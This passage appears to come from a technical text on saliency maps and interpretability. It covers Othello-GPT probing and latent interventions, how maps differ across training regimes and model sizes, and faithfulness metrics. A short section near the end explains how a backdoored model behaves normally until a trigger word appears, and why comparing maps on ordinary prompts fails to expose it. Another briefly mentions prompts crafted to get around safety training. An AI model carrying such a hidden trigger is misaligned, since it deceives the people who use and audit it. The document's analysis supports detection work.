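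Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a language model called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who mapped the small sentiment classifiers.) The model has eight layers, eight attention heads per layer and 512 numbers in each vector. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The input contains no board or rules, so the model has to learn even basic facts, such as C4 being next to C5, from the games.

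The version most relevant here was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that the model hadn't just memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. This removed a quarter of all possible games from training, but the copy's error rate on ordinary test games was still 0.02%.

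A map of tokens would show which earlier moves influenced the prediction, but it would be hard to read because a move affects later ones through the discs it flips. At the start, D5 is white. If black opens with C5, the disc on D5 flips to black, and if white replies with C6, it flips back. D5 has then changed colour twice, although neither token is D5. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts Othello, where the move list directly shows only whether a square is occupied, with chess, where it also shows which piece is there.

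### Reading the board from the activations

To find out whether Othello-GPT tracks the board, Li and colleagues trained probes. A probe takes the model's activation vector x after some layer and predicts whether a given square is black, white or empty. The model itself doesn't change during this training. They tried a linear probe and one with an extra layer:

linear: softmax(Wx)

nonlinear: softmax(W₁ · max(0, W₂x))

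The linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than on a network with random weights. The nonlinear probes' error rate fell to 1.7% after the seventh layer, compared with about 26% on a random network. This gap suggests that the nonlinear probes weren't computing the board themselves from traces of the moves left in the activations, as a powerful probe might. If they were, they should have succeeded on the random network too.

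An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the board that the probe read and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match.

### Changing one square

Training a probe adjusts its weights until its answers fit the activations. Li and colleagues reversed this: they held the weights fixed and adjusted the activations until the probe gave the answer they wanted. If B′ is the board with one square changed, each step is

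x′ = x − α · ∂L(probe(x), B′)/∂x

where L is the probe's error for the new board and α is the step size.

In a toy case, x is a single number and the probe's probability for "black" is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = −2, the probability is 0.12, so the probe classifies the square as white. With a step size of 1, each step raises x by 1 minus the current probability. Three steps take x to −1.12, −0.37 and 0.22. The probability rises to 0.25, 0.41 and 0.56, so the probe now classifies the square as black.

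The real vector stores all 64 squares, so a step meant to change one square could also alter others. Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty for this, but it did not clearly help.

Altering one layer is usually not enough, because each layer brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions in the game, and those still reflect the original board. In one example, Li and colleagues switched the colour of the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, but the probe read the original colour again after the sixth. So they repeated the change after every later layer, always at the last position in the game. After a few repetitions, the next layer stopped undoing it.

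Starting the changes after the fourth layer, which means altering five layers, worked best. In the earliest layers, the model hasn't yet worked out the board reliably. If the changes start too late, the probe detects the new board, but the model has too little computation left to find new moves.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 changes that led to positions reachable in a real game and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. They compared the N legal moves on the new board with the model's top N predictions and counted every illegal move included and every legal move left out.

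| New position | Errors without the intervention | Errors with the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Each wrong prediction counts as two errors, because it also takes a legal move's place on the list. An average of 0.12 therefore means about 6 wrong moves per 100 positions, compared with 134 without the intervention. The result for unreachable positions is more impressive, because the model can't have seen those boards in training. It is strong evidence that Othello-GPT computes its moves from something like a board.

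### The latent saliency map

Once we can change the model's board one square at a time, we can score every square by the effect of changing it. Li and colleagues call the result a latent saliency map, because it alters the model's internal, or latent, representation and leaves the input alone. The algorithm is short:

1. Run the model and record p₀, the probability of the move to be explained.
2. Choose a square s and change its represented state, for example from black to white.
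3. Finish the run and record the new probability pₛ of the same move.
4. Give the square the score p₀ − pₛ.
5. Start again from the original activations and repeat for every other square.

A high score means the move becomes less likely when the square changes. This is leave-one-out ablation again, applied to the board state encoded in the model's activations instead of to the input.

We can work out what the map should look like for an ideal model that gives every legal move the same probability. After the moves C5 and C6, the occupied squares are:

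| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | empty | black | white |
| 5 | black | white | black |
| 6 | white | empty | empty |

Black now has four legal moves: C7, D6, E3 and F4. D6 is legal because the white disc on D5 lies between it and the black disc on D4. The map for D6 would have these scores:

| Disc switched | Legal moves afterwards | Probability of D6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D5 | 5 | 0 | 0.25 |
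| D4 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| E5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| C6 | 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| E4 | 3 | 0.33 | −0.08 |

The two discs that make D6 legal stand out. Three others get small scores even though D6 stays legal without them, because switching them changes how many legal moves share the probability.

In the published maps for the model trained on random games, the squares that make the move legal almost always score higher than the others. Li and colleagues suggest that an experienced Othello player could guess from these maps that the model had learned to play legal moves. They subtract the board's average score before colouring the squares, so the colours show which squares matter more, not whether a score is positive or negative. Maps for a second copy of the model, trained on championship games, highlight many more squares.

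### Squares that the map misses

Some moves trap several discs in a row. Suppose black wants to play at the end of a line that continues with two white discs, a black disc and then an empty square. Whether the move stays legal depends on which disc we change and how:

| Disc | Switched to the other colour | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| First white disc | Illegal | Illegal |
| Second white disc | Still legal | Illegal |
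| Black disc at the end | Illegal | Illegal |

If the second white disc turns black, it becomes the end of a shorter line and the move stays legal. The map therefore highlights only the first of the trapped discs, and Li and colleagues admit that this doesn't quite match how people understand the rule. The map is still correct about the effect of changing a disc's color. The second disc can be either color, but its square must be occupied, and only removing the disc would show that.

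Moves that trap discs along two or more separate lines cause a more serious problem. Changing a single square breaks at most one line, and another keeps the move legal. The squares on these lines may therefore all score close to 0, as repeated sentences do under leave-one-out. A reader of the blank map could easily conclude that the model had ignored the rules.

Changing two squares at once would reveal two redundant lines, but a board has 2,016 pairs of squares, and a move can trap discs along as many as eight lines. Shapley values, estimated by changing squares in random orders, would also give both lines some credit. Li and colleagues leave the problem to future research.

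### "Mine" and "yours"

Othello-GPT stores each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Li and colleagues had trained linear probes to label discs by colour, and when those probes failed, they concluded that no linear probe could read the board. A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong labels.

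As a toy example, suppose one number in the activations is +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. For a black disc, the number is +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A linear probe for "black" can't use this number, because its weight on the number would have to change sign each turn. A probe for "mine" can read it directly. The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so one set of computations for "mine" and "yours" works on every turn.

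With the new labels, linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 75.0% for linear probes with the old labels and 98.7% for nonlinear ones. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports about 99.4% accuracy in each of the upper layers it lists, using a copy of the model in different software. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) objects that separate probes for every square don't treat squares and colours as distinct concepts, and develops probes that do.

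Linear probes also make the intervention much simpler. Each label has a direction in the activations, so changing a square takes one addition per layer:

x′ = x + α · (direction for the new label)

Nanda and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 changed boards and added a new kind of change, erasing a disc.

| Change | No intervention | Gradient steps | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
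| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Adding a direction is at least as accurate and easier to interpret, since we know exactly what changed in the activations. Erasing is also useful for maps, because it could show that the second of two trapped discs matters. But Nanda and colleagues had to alter several layers before the predictions changed reliably.

They found signs that the model uses more than the board state to predict moves late in the game. From about move 30, the model sometimes had the right list of legal moves before the layer where the probes first read the whole board correctly, and this became more common as the board filled up. Near the end of a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may often give the right answer. Interventions on late positions still worked, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without them. A map of squares for a late move is therefore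 meaningful, but it may leave out other computations that lead to the same prediction.

### A linear version of the map

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) made latent saliency maps with the same "mine" and "yours" labels. They altered a single layer and recorded the change in the move's logit. A negative score means that switching the disc makes the move less likely, the opposite of what it means in Li and colleagues' maps.

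Using the logit means the scores don't have to change just because more or fewer moves share the probability, as the scores for C5 and E5 did in the example above. It also lets the map show what prevents a currently illegal move, whose probability is close to 0 and so has little room to fall. In one example, switching a disc to make an illegal move legal raised that move's logit.

The map depends heavily on the layer used to make it. In a second test, Hazineh and colleagues took two possible continuations of a game and altered the activations for one so that they represented the board of the other. The model's logits then came to resemble those for the other board, mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers, the change had no effect, although the probes there were about 99.5% accurate. The model has probably finished using the board to choose its moves by then.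 A map made in the last layer would be blank, and someone reading it might wrongly conclude that no square mattered.

Similar caution applies to a one-layer version of the model, where probes could read much of the model's internal board, but altering that board did not change its moves in the expected way.

Single-layer changes worked for Hazineh and colleagues, while Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues needed to change several layers, but the tests were different. Hazineh and colleagues measured whether the logits moved towards those of the other board, which is easier to achieve than getting the full list of legal moves right. Single-layer maps are probably good enough to show which squares matter, but their scores may understate the effects because later layers restore part of the original board.

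### Other models and other copies of the board

Almost all of this evidence comes from small models with the same design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Because probes can pick up accidental correlations, they compared the models with each other instead. They looked for a linear mapping from one model's final activations to another's, and measured how similar the results were. The similarities ranged from 69% to 97%, which Yuan and Søgaard consider stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier studies provided.

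That conclusion goes too far, because the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and 24% to 38% of their predicted moves on the random games were still illegal. Two models that read the same list of moves could also have similar activations because both represent the moves, whether or not they represent a board. After training on the full set of random games, all seven models made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time, but that shows only that they had learned to play. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

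Yuan and Søgaard also present latent move projections, which are easy to confuse with latent saliency maps. A projection shows the model's five most probable next moves and marks the three squares whose embeddings are most similar to that of the top move. In their examples, the most similar square was next to the top move, so the models had learned something about the layout of the board. But the projection doesn't show which squares drove the move, because they didn't change anything to test its effect on the prediction.

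A latent saliency map could also understate a square's influence if the model stores the board twice, because we might alter one copy while the model uses the other. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested for this by deleting the directions that a probe used for each square in one layer and then training a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which the paper describes as chance level for three labels. That figure is a little strange, because always guessing "empty" was right about 53% of the time in Li and colleagues' data, so it may depend on how the new probe was trained or scored. The result suggests that the layer has no second linear copy of the board, but it doesn't rule out a nonlinear one.

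### Are the altered activations normal?

A latent saliency map measures how the model responds to altered activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined many intervention methods and found that the altered activations often differ from anything the model normally produces. Sometimes this is harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. But an unusual activation can trigger a computation that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour.

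For example, suppose the logit for a move is a + max(0, b − 3), and b never exceeds 3 in a real game. The second term is then always 0, so the logit depends only on a. If an intervention that is supposed to make the move legal raises b from 2 to 5, the logit rises by 2. The experiment looks like a success, but the increase comes entirely from the second term, which the model never uses in a real game. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) calls this kind of change "pernicious" and notes that researchers usually can't check for it directly, because they don't know which interventions on a real network succeeded for the right reason.

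In a real game, Othello-GPT's vectors at all positions come from the same list of moves. After an intervention, the last vector represents one board, while the earlier vectors still come from the moves that led to another. This conflict is presumably why the next layer restored the original colour of C4 and the researchers had to keep repeating the change.

The low error rates make it unlikely that the results arose purely by accident through an unused part of the network. That part would have to produce nearly the right list of legal moves for thousands of different boards, including boards that can't occur in a game. But those tests checked only which moves the model ranked highest. A latent saliency map uses the size of each change in probability, and the unusual activations could account for part of that size even when the list of moves is correct.

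## Can maps reveal how two models were trained differently?

Li and colleagues made latent saliency maps for two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random legal games and the other on human championship games. The random-game model's maps highlight mainly the discs that make a move legal, while the championship model's maps also highlight many other discs. They attribute this difference to the training, because expert moves depend on the whole board and a model that imitates experts should therefore use more of it.

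If they are right, a person could learn something about a model's training from its maps alone. But other differences between the two copies could also scatter high scores across the board.

### Strategy or noise?

| | Random games | Championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Games used for training | 20 million | about 112,000 |
| Illegal top predictions | 0.01% | 5.17% |
| Probe error after layer 4 | 3.4% | 9.4% |
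| Probe error after layer 7 | 1.7% | 11.4% |

Li and colleagues took 140,526 championship games from two websites and set aside a fifth for testing. The random-game model trained on about 178 times as many games as the championship model. After layer 4, where the interventions begin, the probe gets about two of the 64 squares wrong for the random-game model and six for the championship model.

These errors matter because the probe guides the intervention. If the probe doesn't accurately reflect what the model uses, the intervention may change other things as well, and the probability of the move may shift for reasons unrelated to that square. Some of the extra highlights could be such noise.

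Li and colleagues did not rule this out. They report one set of results for the 2,000 test interventions described earlier, which an appendix links to the random-game model, and no separate test for the championship model. They started the interventions at the same layer in both models, but that layer may not suit both. The probe error keeps falling until layer 7 in the random-game model, whereas in the championship model it is lowest after layer 4 and then rises.

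The original test would not work well on the championship model. It compares the N legal moves with the model's top N predictions, but a model that imitates experts well gives hardly any probability to a terrible legal move. It could rank that move below an illegal one, and the test would count this as an error even though it results from learning strategy. A fairer test would check how often the top prediction is legal on the altered board.

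The published maps also show different positions for the two models, and each map explains that model's own top move. The sizes of the scores are hard to compare too. Suppose the random-game model gives four legal moves a probability of 0.25 each, and switching a distant disc makes a corner move legal. Each of the four falls to 0.20, so the disc scores 0.05. The championship model might give its top move 0.6. If the corner move then takes half of the total probability, the original top move falls to 0.3 and the same disc scores 0.3. This score does reflect strategy, because a disc in a corner can never flip and the model has learned to favour corner moves, but the switched disc had nothing to do with why the original move was good.

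Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used a test without probes on models trained on the same two kinds of games. Different openings can lead to the same board, where the same continuations are legal, so a model that tracks the board should accept the same continuations after either opening. The random-game model did well on this test, but the championship model did not, and it also broke down when detours replaced the moves it would have chosen. So the championship model's internal board is probably unreliable, not just hard for a probe to read.

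The shortage of games may explain much of this. In Yuan and Søgaard's experiments, GPT-2's rate of illegal predictions fell as the training set grew, from 49.8% to 5.6% on championship games and from 49.2% to less than 0.1% on random games, of which far more are available.

Signs of strategy inside a model don't prove that it was trained on strategic play either. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained an Othello-GPT only on random games. They analyzed it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features, mostly in layers 2 to 4, predicted which discs were stable, meaning that no later move could flip them. Good players value stable discs, but the training didn't reward good play. The features varied between random seeds, and Du and colleagues concede that these features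 may represent simpler things, such as discs on edges and in corners.

Researchers could test whether strategy explains the scattered maps by training a third copy on 112,000 random games and mapping the same positions. If its maps are as scattered as the championship model's, strategy is not needed to explain them. *MetaOthello* (2026) shows that matching the amount of training data is practical. It trains the same eight-layer network on 20 million games of ordinary Othello and 20 million of each of three variants with different rules. Until someone makes a matched comparison for strategy, the championship maps could reflect strategy, a blurred internal representation of the board, or both. Both seems most likely, since the model learned to predict expert moves and clearly has trouble with the rules.

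### Mapping failures of language models

Tan and colleagues looked for the effects of training in models that people use for ordinary tasks. They first collected wrong answers from small Qwen3 models, then chose one token in each answer to explain:

1. Four large language models each pick the first token at which the answer goes wrong. People check the cases in which at least two of them agree.
2. The contrast token is the highest-ranked alternative that would put the answer back on a correct path.
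3. The case qualifies only if the wrong token's logit is more than 1 above the contrast token's.

AttnLRP, the relevance method described earlier, then divides the difference between the two logits among the tokens of the prompt and the answer so far. Tokens with positive scores support the wrong token, and those with negative scores support the alternative.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Share that qualified | Implied number of cases |
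|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 55 |
| GAIA2 | Long multi-step tasks | 300 | 17.0% | 51 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 37 |
| EvalPlus | Coding | 270 | 19.6% | 53 |

Only about a fifth of the failures qualified. The count may be lower, because an appendix to the paper lists 21 clean cases from IFEval, 17 from MATH and 19 from EvalPlus, and describes these as all the clean cases on those benchmarks.

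The second step was the most common obstacle on IFEval and GAIA2, because about two thirds of the failures on each yielded no suitable contrast token. The study therefore mostly covers mistakes that a single token could fix, and a contrastive map should do well on those. When Tan and colleagues tried looser choices of contrast token on 12 cases, an average of 7.5 of the ten tokens with the highest positive scores stayed the same.

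The location of the mistake was also less certain than the procedure makes it seem. At least two of the four language models chose exactly the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Agreement rose to between 87% and 89% when choices up to three tokens apart counted as a match. But a map explains the prediction at a single position, so a token three places away has a different map.

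### "You are not allowed to use any commas"

In the clearest example, a user asks for a travel itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, without commas. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the series, writes "In the land of thy golden halls" and adds a comma. The maps score how much each input token favors the comma over the contrast token, "and". The word "commas" in the prompt should count against the comma. Its score is clearly negative in the map for the larger Qwen3-4B, but not in the small model's map. Tan and colleagues conclude that the small model gives the instruction too little weight.

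An appendix uses the same case to compare attribution methods and describes AttnLRP as assigning high importance to "not allowed" and "commas". The two descriptions are compatible if the word "commas" made a comma more likely, as mentioning something often does. That would be a different failure from overlooking the word. A developer could check this by deleting the sentence and seeing whether the comma becomes more or less likely.

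On all four benchmarks, the most common diagnosis was that the model gave too little weight to relevant tokens. In the coding cases, the maps often also showed too much weight on an irrelevant token. But nobody knows how much weight would be correct, and whenever a model prefers the wrong token, the evidence for the right one was by definition not enough.

Two readers judged that most failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus were visible in the token maps. But before they discussed their definitions, they agreed on whether a map explained the failure in only 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. After the discussion, they agreed in 88% of EvalPlus cases. The paper gives no second figure for the other benchmarks.

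Some failures became clearer only when Tan and colleagues traced relevance through the layers. In one, Qwen3-0.6B had repeated a request as instructed and should have written an opening double bracket next, but it wrote "First". The token map showed strong evidence for both tokens, though the logit for "First" was 5.25 higher. The trace showed that the evidence for the bracket became stronger than the evidence for "First" at layer 16, before several later layers added more support for "First".

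Many of the mathematics failures remained unexplained even then. In one, the model had to give the next digit of 1.0175 to the power of 20. After 1.4, it preferred 0, but the correct digit is 1, since the answer is about 1.415. The prompt contains all the relevant numbers, but scoring them can't show where the multiplication went wrong. Tan and colleagues expect that explaining such errors will require tracing individual neurons.

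### Larger models and later checkpoints

To see what changes with model size, Tan and colleagues ran the 1.7B and 4B models on Qwen3-0.6B's IFEval failures, using the same prompt, partial answer and pair of tokens. The larger models usually preferred the correct token. Tan and colleagues also added up the scores for the instruction, the rest of the request (the query) and the partial answer. The instruction's total was clearly negative in the larger models but not in the smallest, and the totals for the other two parts were also lower in the larger models.

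They did the same with 13 checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Think, starting from failures at step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The largest change came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, with another between steps 8,000 and 10,000. Both changes were mainly in the totals for the query and the answer, while the instruction's total fell more steadily. Preference tuning, which trains the model to favour better answers over worse ones, lowered all three totals further. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, had a smaller effect.

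Tan and colleagues interpret these shifts as evidence that training corrects failures for the right reasons. This is a stronger claim than that the models improved, and it depends on whether the maps provide evidence beyond the improvement itself.

### The changed logit difference

Although AttnLRP loses some relevance along the way, its scores should add up roughly to the logit difference. If a larger model prefers the correct token, the difference is negative and the total has to be lower. The only new information is how the change is distributed. Suppose a small model prefers a wrong token by 2 logits, and two larger models prefer the correct one by 3:

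| | Small model | Larger model A | Larger model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Query | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Answer so far | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | 2 | −3 | −3 |

The total falls by 5 in both larger models. In A, the instruction accounts for 3 of the 5, which supports the claim that the model learned to follow it. In B, the instruction accounts for only 0.5, and the model may instead have become less likely to write a comma after that kind of phrase.

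Two of Tan and colleagues' observations can't distinguish between such cases, because both would occur even if the maps only restated the logit difference. Where the larger models still failed, the relevance totals were nearly the same at every size. In Olmo 3, relevance fell most at the same checkpoints where the logit difference fell most. Tan and colleagues write that a shift in total relevance reflects the corrected logit difference. They scale each map by its largest score, but this leaves the signs unchanged, so a negative difference still tends to produce negative totals.

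The fall in the instruction's total in the larger Qwen3 models is better evidence, because the overall total could have fallen even if the instruction's total had not. The Olmo 3 result is weaker evidence, because the largest changes were in the query and the answer. For failures to follow an instruction, we might expect the largest change to be in the instruction.

The choice of cases also exaggerates the improvement, because it includes only cases where the smaller model preferred the wrong token by more than 1 logit. Some of those mistakes were largely due to chance, so even a copy of the smaller model trained with a different random seed would probably do better on these cases. Testing the smaller model on an equal number of the larger model's failures would show how much of the change comes from the selection.

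Tan and colleagues' example of a mathematics failure across four model sizes is also less tidy than the general trend they describe. They report the prediction's relevance averaged over the layers, and divide it into relevance from the first token, from other tokens and from the position itself:

| Model size | Total | From the first token | From other tokens | From the position itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
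| 0.6B | 0.693 | −0.145 | 0.246 | 0.118 |
| 1.7B | −1.288 | 0.100 | −0.294 | −0.097 |
| 4B | 0.168 | 0.086 | −0.147 | −0.008 |
| 8B | −0.036 | 0.041 | −0.074 | −0.016 |

The total does not move steadily towards negative values, since it is positive again at 4B. By the paper's definition, the three parts should add up to the total, but for the smallest model they add up to 0.219, which is not the total reported. Unless the parts use a different scale or set of layers, this example can't support a claim about where the improvement came from.

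### Before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that answers requests. *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) studied how this tuning changes a model's behaviour. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared attention weights instead of attribution scores, but used two controls that would be just as useful for saliency maps.

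One study compared attention in LLaMA, a base model, with attention in its instruction-tuned versions, Alpaca and Vicuna. To judge whether a difference was large, it used a reference value, the difference between two versions of Vicuna trained on the same data with only minor changes in the training procedure. On plain sentences, Alpaca and the smaller Vicuna differed from LLaMA by less than this reference value, and only the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna differed by more. Without the reference value, any of these differences could have looked like an effect of instruction tuning.

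Gao and colleagues also put a request before each sentence, such as one to translate it into German. Attention within the sentence changed by more than the yardstick in all the models, including LLaMA, but in the deeper layers the effect weakened in LLaMA and grew in the tuned models. A meaningless prefix of five random words did not produce this pattern. So the base model already responded to instructions, and tuning strengthened the response. Someone who examined only the tuned models would have attributed the whole response to tuning.

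Whether saliency maps reveal a difference in training can depend on the prompts. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) finds that the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B have similar activations on web text but different ones on instructions, mainly in later layers. Maps made from encyclopedia articles might therefore show almost no effect of tuning.

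Tuning can make a model rely less on the prompt, though one might expect the opposite. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) tested base and tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. Tuned models were far more likely to reject a short false statement in the prompt and rely on their own knowledge. Mostly the same attention heads were responsible before and after tuning, with an overlap of 0.60 to 0.82, but their influence had changed. A saliency map scores tokens rather than heads, so it could show that the false statement had lost influence, but not whether the same heads were involved.

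Latent maps pose a further difficulty because tuning can move the layer at which an intervention works. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of how models represent syntax, replacing activations in base models had the greatest effect at the layer where a probe read the information best. In instruction-tuned models, the greatest effect came ten layers later. Altering the same layer in both could therefore leave the tuned model's map blank even though the model used the information.

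A more direct approach is to run both models together. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, feed the tuned model's activations into the corresponding layer of the base model. The base layer's output is the part due to pre-training, and the difference between the two layers' outputs is the part due to tuning. They add up each part over all layers at the last position and compare the lengths of the resulting vectors:

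TuCo = length of tuning part / (length of pre-training part + length of tuning part)

If the lengths are 2 and 8, the result is 0.2. TuCo was much lower for web text than for chat prompts. It was also lower for prompts that used tricks to get around a model's safety training, especially when the tricks worked. TuCo gives one number per prompt, so it can't show which words the tuning made more important, but it could identify prompts where comparing two maps is worthwhile.

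### Clean and backdoored models

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a rare word that an attacker chose during training. A good comparison of its saliency maps with those of a clean model should reveal the trigger.

A toy classifier might score a text by adding up its words' effects, while a backdoored copy also subtracts 10 when the word "cobalt" appears. For "a cobalt blue delight", "cobalt" scores 0 in the clean model's map and −10 in the backdoored model's map, so subtracting one map from the other identifies the trigger. For any text without the trigger, such as "a pure delight", the two maps are identical.

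Similar maps on ordinary prompts are therefore no evidence that a model is clean. Someone who doesn't know the trigger may never test a prompt that contains it, and the map adds little once the trigger is known. A more realistic use is to investigate a suspicious answer after the model has given it. Even then, the two models may differ for harmless reasons, so an investigator needs to know how large such differences usually are.

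### Controls for a fair comparison

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical medical chatbot that recommends urgent care in 90% of emergencies before an update and 20% after it. Maps made with integrated gradients might show that "mild" had gained influence and "chest pain" had lost it. Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that the maps wouldn't explain the change, because they don't establish that the update caused the shift in influence or that the shift caused the worse advice.

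The maps should at least use the same prompt and explain the same pair of tokens. If each map explains its own model's top answer, the maps may differ only because the answers do. A base model and its tuned version usually share a vocabulary, but the tuned version was trained with markers around each message. A prompt with the markers is unfamiliar to the base model, and one without them is unfamiliar to the tuned model, so it is best to try both.

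Differences in scale can also mislead. Suppose tuning doubles all of a model's logits. Its preferred tokens stay the same, but every gradient × input score doubles. Two words that scored 1.5 and 0.5 now score 3 and 1, so subtracting the maps makes both words look more important, even though their shares of the total are still 75% and 25%. But dividing by the total to get shares gives huge values when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values avoids this, but it hides any real change in the overall strength of the evidence. Publishing the raw scores with the shares lets readers see that change too.

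Two models trained in the same way can have different maps, even with identical prompts and suitable scaling, because training starts from random weights and usually presents the examples in random order. A researcher therefore needs several models trained in each way, differing only in the random seed. For a fine-tuned model, Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend a placebo control to separate the effect of the update from ordinary drift during training. One option is to give the base model the same amount of further training on unrelated text.

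Suppose we train three Othello models on random games and three on championship games, make saliency maps of the same positions for all six, and measure how much the maps differ between each pair of models. If the average difference is 0.30 for pairs trained on the same kind of game and 0.32 for pairs trained on different kinds, the kind of game has little effect on the maps. If the second average is 0.60, the kind of game probably does affect them.

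We can test whether chance could produce such a gap by shuffling the models' labels and seeing how often another grouping gives a gap as large. Six models can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. Five models of each kind allow 126 groupings and a p-value as low as 0.008. More maps from the same six models would measure those models more precisely but wouldn't lower the 0.1 limit, because there would still be only six training runs. Li and colleagues repeated their probe experiments with 100 random seeds and found that the error rates hardly changed, but their maps compare only one model of each kind.

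If researchers had several models of each kind, they could also run a blind test by removing the labels from the maps and asking experienced Othello players which models had learned from experts. They would have to include models trained on equally small sets of random games, so that players couldn't identify the expert-trained models just by scattered noise in the maps.

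## How can anyone tell whether a map is right?

There is no correct saliency map to check others against, so researchers test something easier instead:

| What researchers do | What they learn |
|---|---|
| Remove the highest-scoring tokens | Whether the model's output depends on them |
| Remove them from the training data and retrain | Whether the task can be learned without them |
| Randomize the model's weights or training labels | Whether the map depends on what the model learned |
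| Plant evidence that the model has to use | Whether the map finds it |

A map can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Removing the top tokens

Two common measures come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. Both use the k highest-scoring tokens:

comprehensiveness = p(answer | whole text) − p(answer | text without the top k)

sufficiency = p(answer | whole text) − p(answer | only the top k)

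A good map should have high comprehensiveness, meaning that the probability of the model's prediction falls sharply when the highlighted tokens are removed. It should also have low sufficiency, meaning that the probability falls little when only those tokens are kept. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.

A deletion curve removes tokens one at a time, starting with the highest score, and records the probability of the prediction at each step. If the map is right, the curve should fall quickly. An insertion curve starts from an empty or neutral input and adds tokens in the same order, so it should rise quickly.

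A classifier might give the review "not a good film" a 0.9 probability of being negative. Removing "not" lowers that probability to 0.1, removing "good" lowers it to 0.6, and removing both lowers it to 0.5. The words "a" and "film" have no effect.

| Map's ranking | Comprehensiveness, k = 1 | Sufficiency, k = 1 | Probability after removing 1, 2, 3 and 4 words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, good, film, a | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.40 |
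| good, not, film, a | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.53 |
| film, a, not, good | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.60 |

The first map scores best on every measure. The second map also ranks both important words highest, but its sufficiency is worse than that of the third map, which ranks them last, because "good" on its own points to a positive review. With k = 2, the first two maps tie, at 0.4 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency. A single value of k can therefore mislead, and many papers instead report the area under a curve over many values of k.

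These tests are still standard. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses deletion and insertion to test maps of whole responses from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text as input. Jantsch and colleagues use nearly the same tests, which they call "disruption" and "recovery".

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) computed both kinds of curve for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They removed or added 5% of the tokens at a time and measured how often the predicted class changed. The table averages results over two sets of film reviews and one set of yes/no questions about a passage. Value Zeroing measures the effect of setting a token's internal representation to zero, and DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline backward through the network.

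| Method | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.150 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.276 | 0.152 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.266 | 0.142 |
| Gradient × input | 0.265 | 0.144 |
| Gradient | 0.246 | 0.152 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.245 | 0.153 |
| Random scores | 0.231 | 0.213 |

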